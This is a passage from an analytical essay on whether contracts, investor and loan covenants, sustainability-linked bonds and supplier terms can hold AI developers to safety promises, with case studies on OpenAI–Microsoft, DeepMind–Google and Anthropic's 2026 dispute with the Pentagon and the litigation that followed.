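| 2023 | The board, reportedly bound by a test of about $100bn in profits | The same | Microsoft invested another $10bn |
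| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusivity, revenue share and research methods, but not models or products | Microsoft backed the restructuring and gave up first refusal on computing; OpenAI extended its licence and bought more cloud services |
| April 2026 | Nobody, since nothing depends on it | Nothing | Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted a cap on its revenue share; OpenAI gave up the AGI clause |

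The last trade looks reasonable for both companies. OpenAI gained customers, and Microsoft got rid of a risk that it could not easily measure. But OpenAI had presented the original clause as a protection for humanity, which had no say in the change because it was not a party to the contract. Moore and Hart pointed out that the two parties to a contract can always agree to cancel it.

OpenAI may still have a way to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft. It told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise the technology. Under the October agreement, research had included models meant only for internal use. OpenAI could therefore probably withhold a model from Microsoft by never selling it to anyone, but it would give up far more than it would have under the 2019 contract. A declaration under that contract would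 have cut off Microsoft while leaving OpenAI free to decide what else to do with the model.

### Whether any investor has asked for safety

No investor in a leading AI developer is publicly known to have obtained a covenant requiring the developer to follow its safety policy, though one could exist in private. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15bn in OpenAI by the end of March and another $35bn later. GeekWire found that the companies had blacked out much of the public filing, including what counts as a serious breach and which events would release Amazon from paying the $35bn. The hidden terms could include a safety covenant, but outsiders could not rely on one they had never seen and would not find out if Amazon waived it.

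The visible terms concern commercial events. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and had to buy them if OpenAI went public or reached an undisclosed milestone. The obligation would otherwise lapse at the end of 2028. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes had reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money might depend on OpenAI achieving AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop at AGI. Amazon had paid the full $50bn by early August, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon could pay early, so the payment does not show whether OpenAI had reached the milestone.

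The 2024 investors made their $6.6bn repayable if OpenAI did not restructure by a deadline. They could in principle have made the same sum repayable if OpenAI released a model without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. That condition would have been harder to draft, because anyone can check whether a company has changed its legal form, but OpenAI's own staff and chief executive judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. The investors would therefore have needed an outside assessor, as well as a veto over amendments to the framework so that OpenAI could not avoid the condition by changing the requirements.

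Competition to invest is probably the main reason no investor has insisted on a safety term. OpenAI's round in October 2024 was the largest venture capital raise up to that time, and OpenAI was popular enough to ask investors not to fund its rivals. An investor that demanded a veto over changes to the safety policy could easily have lost its place to one that didn't. In February 2026 Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia together committed $110bn. Any one of them might have had enough leverage to ask for a safety term, but each also had a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. Alongside Amazon's investment, for instance, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100bn on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, and a long pause at OpenAI could delay some of that income.

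Many large stakes also carry no votes, including Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. An investor doesn't need votes to enforce a contract, and a covenant might be a good substitute. But an investor with neither votes nor a board seat may learn about a breach late, and one that has accepted no say over how the company is run is unlikely to insist on a say over its safety tests.

Even if an investor obtained a safety covenant, the remedy would belong to the investor, who might not enforce it. Under the Amazon agreement, either company can ask a court to make the other perform its obligations, but damages cannot exceed the amount Amazon has not yet invested. None of the damages would go to people harmed by an unsafe model.

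An invented example shows why an investor might waive a safety covenant. A developer is worth $800bn, and an investor with a 5% stake, worth $40bn, has a covenant that lets it block the release of a model until the safeguards are ready. Releasing the model early would raise the developer's value by 5% if all went well, but there is a 1% chance of an accident that would make the company worthless and do $1 trillion of harm to other people. The investor would gain $2bn if all went well and has an expected loss of about $0.4bn from an accident, so it waives the covenant, even though the expected harm to other people is $10bn.

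The investor would refuse only if the chance of an accident reached nearly 5%, when the expected harm to others would be almost $50bn. A bigger stake would not make the investor more careful, because its possible gains and losses would grow in proportion. Owning a broader range of investments might. A pension fund with shares in most of the economy would bear some of the harm through its other holdings, so it would have more reason to enforce a safety covenant than a company that also sells the developer its computing power.

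### The Windfall Clause

A contract could also try to bind a developer for the benefit of people who are not investors. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, which it defines as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs that transform the economy. The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, and particularly towards reducing any harm from the AI that generated the profits.

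The proposal raises the same problem of credibility, although it does not require a company to build AI safely. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes it as a middle way that companies could adopt voluntarily, because of concern that taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories earned monopoly profits. Adopting it would also let a company show that it was pursuing advanced AI for the common good.

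The proposal is attractive mainly because a developer signs long before it might have to pay. Suppose a developer that now loses money promises to donate half of any annual profit above $500bn, and has a 1% chance of earning $900bn in a given future year. It would then owe $200bn, but when it signs, its expected cost for that year is only $2bn. Directors and shareholders may accept that in exchange for goodwill. Because the expected cost is so low at signing, the signature is weak evidence of what the company will do if it later owes the full $200bn and is one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

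*The Windfall Clause* presents the idea to stimulate debate, not as a foolproof solution, and there are several reasons to doubt that anyone could enforce it. A promise to humanity gives no particular person an obvious right to sue, so the contract would need a named recipient, such as a foundation. A cautious foundation might well settle if the company offered $50bn immediately and threatened ten years of litigation over the rest. The company could also keep its reported profits below the threshold by spending more on research or moving income to an affiliate. Finally, a court would have to collect the money from a company that a government might depend on for defence or tax revenue.

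OpenAI's profit caps worked much like a windfall clause but avoided some of these problems. They had a named beneficiary, the nonprofit, which also controlled the company that owed it the money. But the nonprofit's own board agreed to end the caps before the nonprofit had received anything from them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously.

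The nonprofit received a 26% stake in return. If the caps had added up to $500bn, ignoring their annual increases, and OpenAI had returned $500bn to its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $130bn from the stake. If OpenAI had returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI returned about $676bn. The nonprofit also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference. Overall, it gave up most of its claim on very large returns for a share of smaller ones, which is the opposite of what a windfall clause is meant to do.

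Crouse quotes Altman's explanation that capped profits made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not now that there are many. Ordinary shares are also simpler, which matters to a company that needs to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. But if competition had made enormous profits unlikely, keeping the caps would have cost investors very little, yet investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring that removed them.

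## What loan covenants and sustainability-linked bonds show about binding terms in finance

No investor in a leading AI developer has publicly disclosed a safety covenant, so outsiders can't study how one works in practice. But ordinary companies have borrowed under covenants for decades. Listed American companies must file their important loan agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and economists have used these filings to study what happened to the covenants.

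### A test, a breach and a waiver

Some covenants forbid certain actions, such as paying large dividends or taking on more debt. A financial covenant sets a number the borrower must stay above or below, such as a minimum net worth of $1bn, and lenders usually check it every quarter. A borrower whose net worth then falls to $999m is in default, even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then refuse further credit, demand the whole loan back and seize any collateral.

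Lenders seldom go that far, according to *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023). They usually examine the borrower more closely and grant a waiver, which excuses the breach for a fixed period. In return they may ask for a higher interest rate, a smaller credit line or early repayment of part of the loan.

A borrower that expects to breach a covenant can also ask for new terms beforehand. In early 2019 Orion Group Holdings, a construction company, feared it would miss its covenants and went to its lead bank. In May it signed the sixth amendment to the loan. Griffin and colleagues count such cases as violations, which seems right, since counting only formal breaches would miss borrowers that sought new terms early.

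### How often loans change

In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) took a random sample of 1,000 loan agreements that publicly traded American companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The average loan was for $450m over 3.3 years. They read each borrower's later filings to find the first change to the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date. They did not count changes that the contract already provided for, such as a higher rate after a credit downgrade.

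Of the 853 loans whose outcomes could be traced, borrowers and lenders renegotiated 645 before they were due. Longer loans were more likely to be renegotiated early.

| Stated length of the loan | Loans | Share renegotiated early |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 194 | 27% |
| 1 to 3 years | 172 | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 255 | 94% |
| Over 5 years | 232 | 98% |

Over 90% of all loans longer than a year were renegotiated. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were linked to a breached covenant or a missed payment. More often, the company wanted a larger or longer loan because it had grown or credit had become cheaper. On average, renegotiation came after 538 days, less than halfway through the loan's stated life.

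These figures understate how often the contracts changed, because Roberts and Sufi recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan and left out amendments that changed only the covenants. Roberts found in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about every nine months.

Changing a loan's interest rate or repayment date often requires the consent of every lender, and the average loan in the 2009 sample had between eight and nine. Yet the number of lenders made little difference to whether a loan was renegotiated. A consent right preserves a term only if someone who holds the right would lose from the change, and a lender who collects a fee and makes a bigger loan to a healthy borrower does not lose. Because both sides wanted most of these changes, the 90% figure is a poor guide to how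 often lenders would agree to drop a safety promise.

The original terms had more influence on what the borrower got. In many loans, the interest rate rises automatically if the borrower's cash flow worsens. After a bad year, companies with these loans were more likely to renegotiate and end up with less credit at a higher rate, because the automatic increase gave them a reason to renegotiate.

### What happens to the borrower after a breach

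Studies of what companies do after a breach suggest that covenants do more than determine who has to be consulted.

Such studies are difficult because a company in breach is usually doing badly and would probably cut its spending anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, addressed this by comparing companies close to a covenant's threshold. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1bn, a company with $0.95bn is much the same business as one with $1.05bn, but only the poorer one has given its lender the right to call in the loan. They studied loans from 1994 to 2005 with covenants on net worth or on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). Companies' investment fell by about 13% after a breach.

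After a covenant breach, lenders can influence what a company does without calling in the loan. Chart House, a restaurant company, reported in 2003 that its lenders had waived its breach of two covenants and that it was postponing any major remodelling of its restaurants while it continued talks with them. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that after a breach companies made fewer acquisitions, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to change their chief executive. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* found that the cuts to jobs and investment were made in side businesses and at less productive sites, which suggests that lenders had some understanding of where cuts made sense.

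Chava and Roberts warn against reading a fall in investment as either good or bad for the company. More than half of the violations that Griffin and colleagues examined led to no significant change in the loan. So a covenant lets the lender object, and in a large minority of cases the lender has something to object to and gets its way. These figures don't include companies that behaved cautiously to avoid a breach.

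Some covenants restrain a borrower without giving the lender control. An incurrence covenant, common in riskier debt, forbids specific acts once the company has crossed a threshold. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment also drops suddenly when these covenants take effect. This is encouraging for anyone writing a safety covenant, because it means the lender doesn't have to watch closely or have strong opinions.

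However, lenders have come to use fewer financial covenants and looser thresholds, which is largely why the share of listed American companies reporting a violation fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. Griffin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between flagging healthy borrowers and missing troubled ones. The share of healthy borrowers that violated a covenant fell from over 5% to under 0.5%, which avoided many unnecessary negotiations. But the share of troubled borrowers that violated one also fell, from above 70% to about 50%. The researchers attribute most of the trend to borrowers having become larger, and some of it to investors' enthusiasm in the 2010s.

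Hwang et al. (2024) studied 7,638 loan agreements and found that governance covenants are disappearing too, including those that might let a lender engage with the borrower's board. Those are the loan terms that most resemble having a say over an AI developer's safety policy.

### When every bondholder has to agree

A company that borrows from one bank can settle its problems in a meeting. *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1996) uses a formal model to show that making renegotiation harder can be useful, because a manager who expects a painful negotiation after a default will try harder to avoid defaulting. But the negotiation is just as painful when the default is not the manager's fault.

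The study of investment gives some support for this. After a breach, companies with a single lender cut quarterly investment by 2.3% of their capital, while those with a large group of lenders cut it by only 0.3%. Chava and Roberts take this to mean that companies with many lenders had behaved better beforehand, so there was less to correct. It might also mean that large groups of lenders are bad at intervening, and I don't think we can tell from the figures which explanation is right.

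American law makes publicly issued bonds especially hard to change. Under section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a majority of bondholders cannot change the amount owed, the interest or the due date for any holder who doesn't consent. A company that can't pay must therefore offer to exchange the old bonds for shares or for new bonds on easier terms, and any holder may refuse.

*The Voting Prohibition in Bond Workouts* (Roe, 1987) uses a small example to show why bondholders refuse deals that would leave them all better off. Two people have each lent $1 to a company that is now worth only $1. If they swapped their bonds for shares, the company would avoid bankruptcy and be worth 20 cents more. If both swap, each ends up with 60 cents. If only one swaps, the company can pay the other the full $1, which leaves 20 cents for the one who swapped. If neither swaps, each gets 50 cents.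 Each person does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and the extra 20 cents is lost.

This can be expensive. *The New Bond Workouts* (Bratton and Levitin, 2018) collects estimates that an exchange costs 0.6% or 2.5% of a company's assets. The direct costs of a bankruptcy average 6.5%, and the indirect costs may be 10% or more. Most studies of the 1980s and 1990s found that no more than half of exchange offers succeeded. But about half of the companies that completed an exchange later went bankrupt, so the rule can't have caused all the bankruptcies.

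Exchanges have mostly succeeded since 2008, although the law is the same. Companies now negotiate with a few large institutions and put pressure on the other bondholders. One common method is the exit consent, in which holders who accept the offer also vote to strip protections from the old bonds, leaving anyone who refuses with a worse bond.

Education Management Corporation, which ran for-profit colleges, planned to move its business to a new subsidiary and warned noteholders that those who did not consent would not be paid. Creditors with 98% of the debt agreed, according to the copy of the court's opinion at Hall Approved. The one holdout, Marblegate Asset Management, sued under section 316(b). It lost on appeal in January 2017, when two of the three judges held that the section protects a bondholder's legal right to payment but not the practical ability to collect, according to the Harvard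 Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable's *Second Circuit Rules on § 316(b) in Marblegate* (2017).

Marblegate had about the strongest consent right that finance offers, but the borrower left its promise unchanged and moved the assets out of Marblegate's reach. An AI developer that could not amend a safety promise could similarly leave it in place and train or release the next model through an affiliate that had never made such a promise.

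### Enel's missed target

Sustainability-linked bonds come closer to a safety covenant, because the promise is about harm to other people. The borrower can spend the money it raises on anything, but it sets itself a target, often for cutting emissions, and pays more interest if it misses. Enel, an Italian energy company, issued the first such bond in 2019.

Enel had promised that by 2023 its power stations would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. It reported 229 grams for 2022, so it needed to cut that rate by 35% in a single year. It missed the target and blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

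Enel's penalty was an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest. That comes to about €14m a year on five bonds worth €5.75bn, and about $12m a year on another $4.75bn of dollar bonds. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the total at around €25m a year. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put it at roughly €83m over the remaining life of the bonds and called it the most significant penalty in the market so far.

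The bonds worked very well in one respect, because the penalty applied with no waiver and no argument about fault, even though Enel had a decent excuse. But the price the bonds set for missing the target was low. Leung (2024), an analyst at an energy think tank, had written a month earlier that the extra interest would be insignificant to Enel's finances. Greece's Public Power Corporation had already missed a target for similar reasons. It owed an extra half a percentage point on €775m, or about €4m a year, and Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reported that the effect on its cost of financing was limited.

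The money also went to the bondholders, who had not suffered from the emissions. On the day Enel announced the increase, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the link. An investor who holds such a bond is a little better off if the company misses its target. This is Williamson's problem of the hostage-holder who hopes to keep the hostage. IPE quoted an investor's concern that events like this could weaken companies' motivation to perform.

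Enel's target was at least demanding. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* says many investors suspect that other targets are not, and have trouble imagining how some issuers would ever miss theirs. This is an asset manager's impression of the market rather than a measurement. But the bonds do leave room for abuse, because the label usually lets issuers borrow at a slightly lower interest rate.

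In a hypothetical example, a company issues a ten-year bond of €1bn, and the sustainability-linked label lowers its interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, saving it €10m over the ten years. If the company misses its target at the end of the eighth year, it pays an extra 0.25 points for the last two years, or €5m. It would still be €5m better off than if it had issued an ordinary bond. If the terms let it repay the bond after eight years, it could avoid the penalty by doing so.

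### Writing a covenant about safety

Lenders prefer to test figures that an accountant can look up, which is far easier than judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Chava and Roberts chose to study covenants on net worth and the current ratio partly because other covenants were too ambiguous to compare, since even the word "debt" means different things in different loans.

A safety covenant could instead test simpler facts, such as whether outside assessors had the model for 30 days before its release, or whether the developer had changed its safety policy without telling the lender. A developer with poor safeguards might still pass such tests. But a covenant based on a sensitive test of dangerous abilities would probably be breached often, and the lender would get used to waiving it.

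Lenders have somewhat more reason than shareholders to refuse a waiver, because they don't share in the profits from an early release. In the earlier example, an $800bn developer would gain $40bn from an early release with a 1% chance of a ruinous accident. A lender owed $10bn has an expected loss of $100m and nothing to gain, so unlike a shareholder, it won't waive the covenant for free. But it should accept any fee above $100m, which is only 0.25% of the developer's gain and 1% of the expected harm to everyone else.

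An automatic penalty like the one in Enel's bonds would at least take that decision away from the lender, but it would have to be much larger than Enel's. In the earlier example, the developer saves $600m by dropping a delay and loses $200m in reputation, so the penalty would have to exceed $400m. An extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on $20bn of bonds for four years comes to only $200m.

A developer with plenty of cash can also repay the loan and leave. Roberts and Sufi note that most private loans carry no penalty for early repayment, which makes a borrower's threat to leave credible. But only 11% of renegotiations brought in a new lead lender. Chava and Roberts also found that companies with a lot of cash cut their investment more after a breach than companies with little, which suggests that they could not simply ignore their lenders. However, the typical loan in that study was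 only $20m to $25m, so the finding is weak evidence about a company that can raise tens of billions from investors competing to fund it. A covenant would constrain a developer more if it needed new loans every year to pay for data centres.

Disclosure may be the easiest part of ordinary lending to carry over. SEC rules require a listed company to report any uncured breach of a covenant and, if the lender has waived the breach for a stated period, the size of the debt and the length of the waiver. A listed developer would probably have to disclose the waiver of a safety covenant in a large loan. The disclosure might still come too late to matter, because companies report quarterly and the model could have been on sale for weeks by then.

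## Two contracts with a stronger party: DeepMind with Google, Anthropic with the Pentagon

Developers sometimes seek promises from others, just as lenders and attorneys general seek promises from them. When DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014, it wanted limits on how Google could use its technology. Anthropic wanted two limits on how the American military could use Claude. Each developer depended on the other party, DeepMind for money and computers and Anthropic for government business.

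### What DeepMind got from Google

The contract of sale has never become public, so the evidence for its terms comes from DeepMind's founders and from mostly anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Information reported in January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in later interviews that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement between the two companies. According to its source, the agreement would put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

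*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that Google would not make the kind of military deal it has since signed. That may be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell whether the condition was a legally enforceable clause or an assurance given in a meeting.

Outsiders know little more about the board. Google did not publish its members' names, and neither company has released any minutes. Press accounts that rely on insiders describe a single meeting in 2015, hosted by Elon Musk at his company SpaceX. Musk co-founded OpenAI, a direct competitor, later that year.

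DeepMind's founders then sought a legal structure that would protect them better than a promise. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed, among other ideas, a form used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spinout as another option. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. DeepMind's work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, even though Google's own conduct was in question. This account also comes from people familiar with the talks, but it is fairly specific.

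Whatever the 2014 terms said, DeepMind was badly placed to enforce them after the sale. Before it, the founders had bargaining power because they could refuse to sell, and Facebook was also interested in buying. Afterwards, Google owned the company to which it had made the promise. To sue its parent, a subsidiary would need the support of directors whom the parent can replace. The founders could threaten to leave, but that threat weakens as a laboratory grows and other people learn to run it. To keep the promise enforceable after they lost their bargaining power, they would have needed to give the right to enforce it to someone Google did not control, such as an outside trustee.

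The promise also became harder to interpret after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. A ban on military use of "DeepMind's technology" makes sense while DeepMind is a separate laboratory with its own research, but it is much less clear what the ban covers when the combined group builds the Gemini models, Google's main AI product.

### Google's weapons pledge

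Google's own promise about weapons is much better documented, because Google published it. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google issued AI principles. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version without the list. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

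Google amended the principles unilaterally. The principles didn't require anyone outside the company to consent, and the employees whose protests had produced them had no contract to enforce. Demis Hassabis, who said that in 2014 he had obtained a ban on military use, was by then a senior Google executive and put his name to the explanation of the change.

In 2026 Google signed an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over it, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Hassabis had passed a proposal from Turner to senior policy staff, who still had it when Google signed. Turner says the contract has no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI, and that its terms are weaker than OpenAI's. He opposed the deal, and Google has not published the contract, so his account of the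 wording deserves some caution. But nobody disputes that Google now does the kind of work DeepMind's founders had wanted to rule out.

Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change and that the company must operate with "absolute intention and velocity". A promise that depends on one founder's standing inside a company lasts no longer than that founder's tenure.

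### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic remained independent of the Pentagon, so it could still say no. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had specialised models called Claude Gov from March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

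These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably never have known. Even if it had found out, the contract would have given it little more than grounds to object.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of research, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

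On 24 February, the day Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its safety policy, Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while compelling Anthropic to supply it implies that the Pentagon can't do without it.

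Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. Schelling had warned in his essay on bargaining that talks break down when a party commits itself to a position the other side cannot accept. By late February both sides had made such commitments. Hegseth had ordered the term into every contract, and Amodei had told the public that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept it. Either could still have given way, but would have had to do so publicly.

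On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, and he made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The negotiation therefore continued after the designation, but the two sides never signed.

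A supplier that refuses a customer's terms ordinarily loses only that customer, which here would have meant a contract worth up to $200m. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. A lender or an investor can withdraw only its own money, but the government could also try to make other companies stop trading with the developer, because it writes the rules for its contractors.

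Anthropic did not have to take that risk. It could have given up the last two limits as it had the others, and no American worried about surveillance could have sued. Its refusal is therefore good evidence of what the company cared about in February 2026, but no binding mechanism would have kept the limits in place if management had changed its mind.

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful military use

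The government's argument is partly about democracy. Congress makes the law and voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while a supplier's executives answer to neither Congress nor voters. In this view, a company that forbids a lawful use of AI is making military policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

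The limits also pose a practical problem. A term like "mass surveillance" is vague, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to settle its meaning with a company's lawyers. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the required call gave the government its best example of a company trying to join the chain of command.

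Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that, having built and tested Claude, it was well placed to know. It also said AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported Anthropic in court with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and argued that current law does not adequately limit surveillance by AI. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

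The reply is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer that says its product is unfit for some purpose isn't commanding anybody. Anthropic gave a technical reason for the surveillance limit, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it mostly argued that the law should be stricter. The government can fairly answer that Congress should decide that. Still, a company may decline to sell something because it dislikes how the buyer will use it, and the buyer may go elsewhere. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. The government's argument shows why it was entitled to use one of them, but not why it also had to tell Anthropic's other customers to leave.

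### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two places. The law at issue in California, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March 2026, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that Section 3252 did not cover what Anthropic had done.

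Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two limits already in place. The memo justifying the designation came one business day after Hegseth announced it. In March the government said Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to installed models, the government said its real worry was that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. Anthropic called this a designation "in search of a justification" in a brief quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

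Lin's ruling protected Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose a supplier that imposed no restrictions. A complete victory in court could therefore spare Anthropic punishment for refusing to drop its limits without preventing surveillance with another company's model.

The second law, Section 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it "or otherwise manipulate" it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend this designation. According to *Case*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

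On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring bad intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. The opinion noted that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. In the example the government repeatedly cited in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

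The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract despite its years of campaigning for AI safety, and acted only once Anthropic had finally rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Lin noted that the limits had caused no trouble for two years and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Both readings fit the dates, because that statement was both public speech and the rejection of the term. The insults in the announcements and the attempt to ban unrelated business fit Lin's reading better, because the Pentagon would have needed neither if it simply wanted different terms.

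Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought Congress had hostile acts such as sabotage in mind. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Together the rulings left a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it can't make them cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek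 (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

So far Anthropic seems to have suffered much less harm than it feared. The injunction stopped the widest measures within a month, and the appeals court noted that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900bn after its exclusion. The government also still wanted its products. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, around April. The same refusal would have been far more dangerous for a supplier without a product that the government badly wanted, or without the money to fight two lawsuits at once.

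### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government cut Anthropic off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two limits and has a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the published wording allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

| Terms | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What the developer can check |
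|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for military users | Forbids lethal autonomous warfare | Forbids mass surveillance | Cannot see the military's requests |
| The Pentagon's demand | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | No separate limit to check |
| OpenAI, as announced on 28 February | Forbids independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Runs the models in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff |
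| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | No change | Forbids intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No change |

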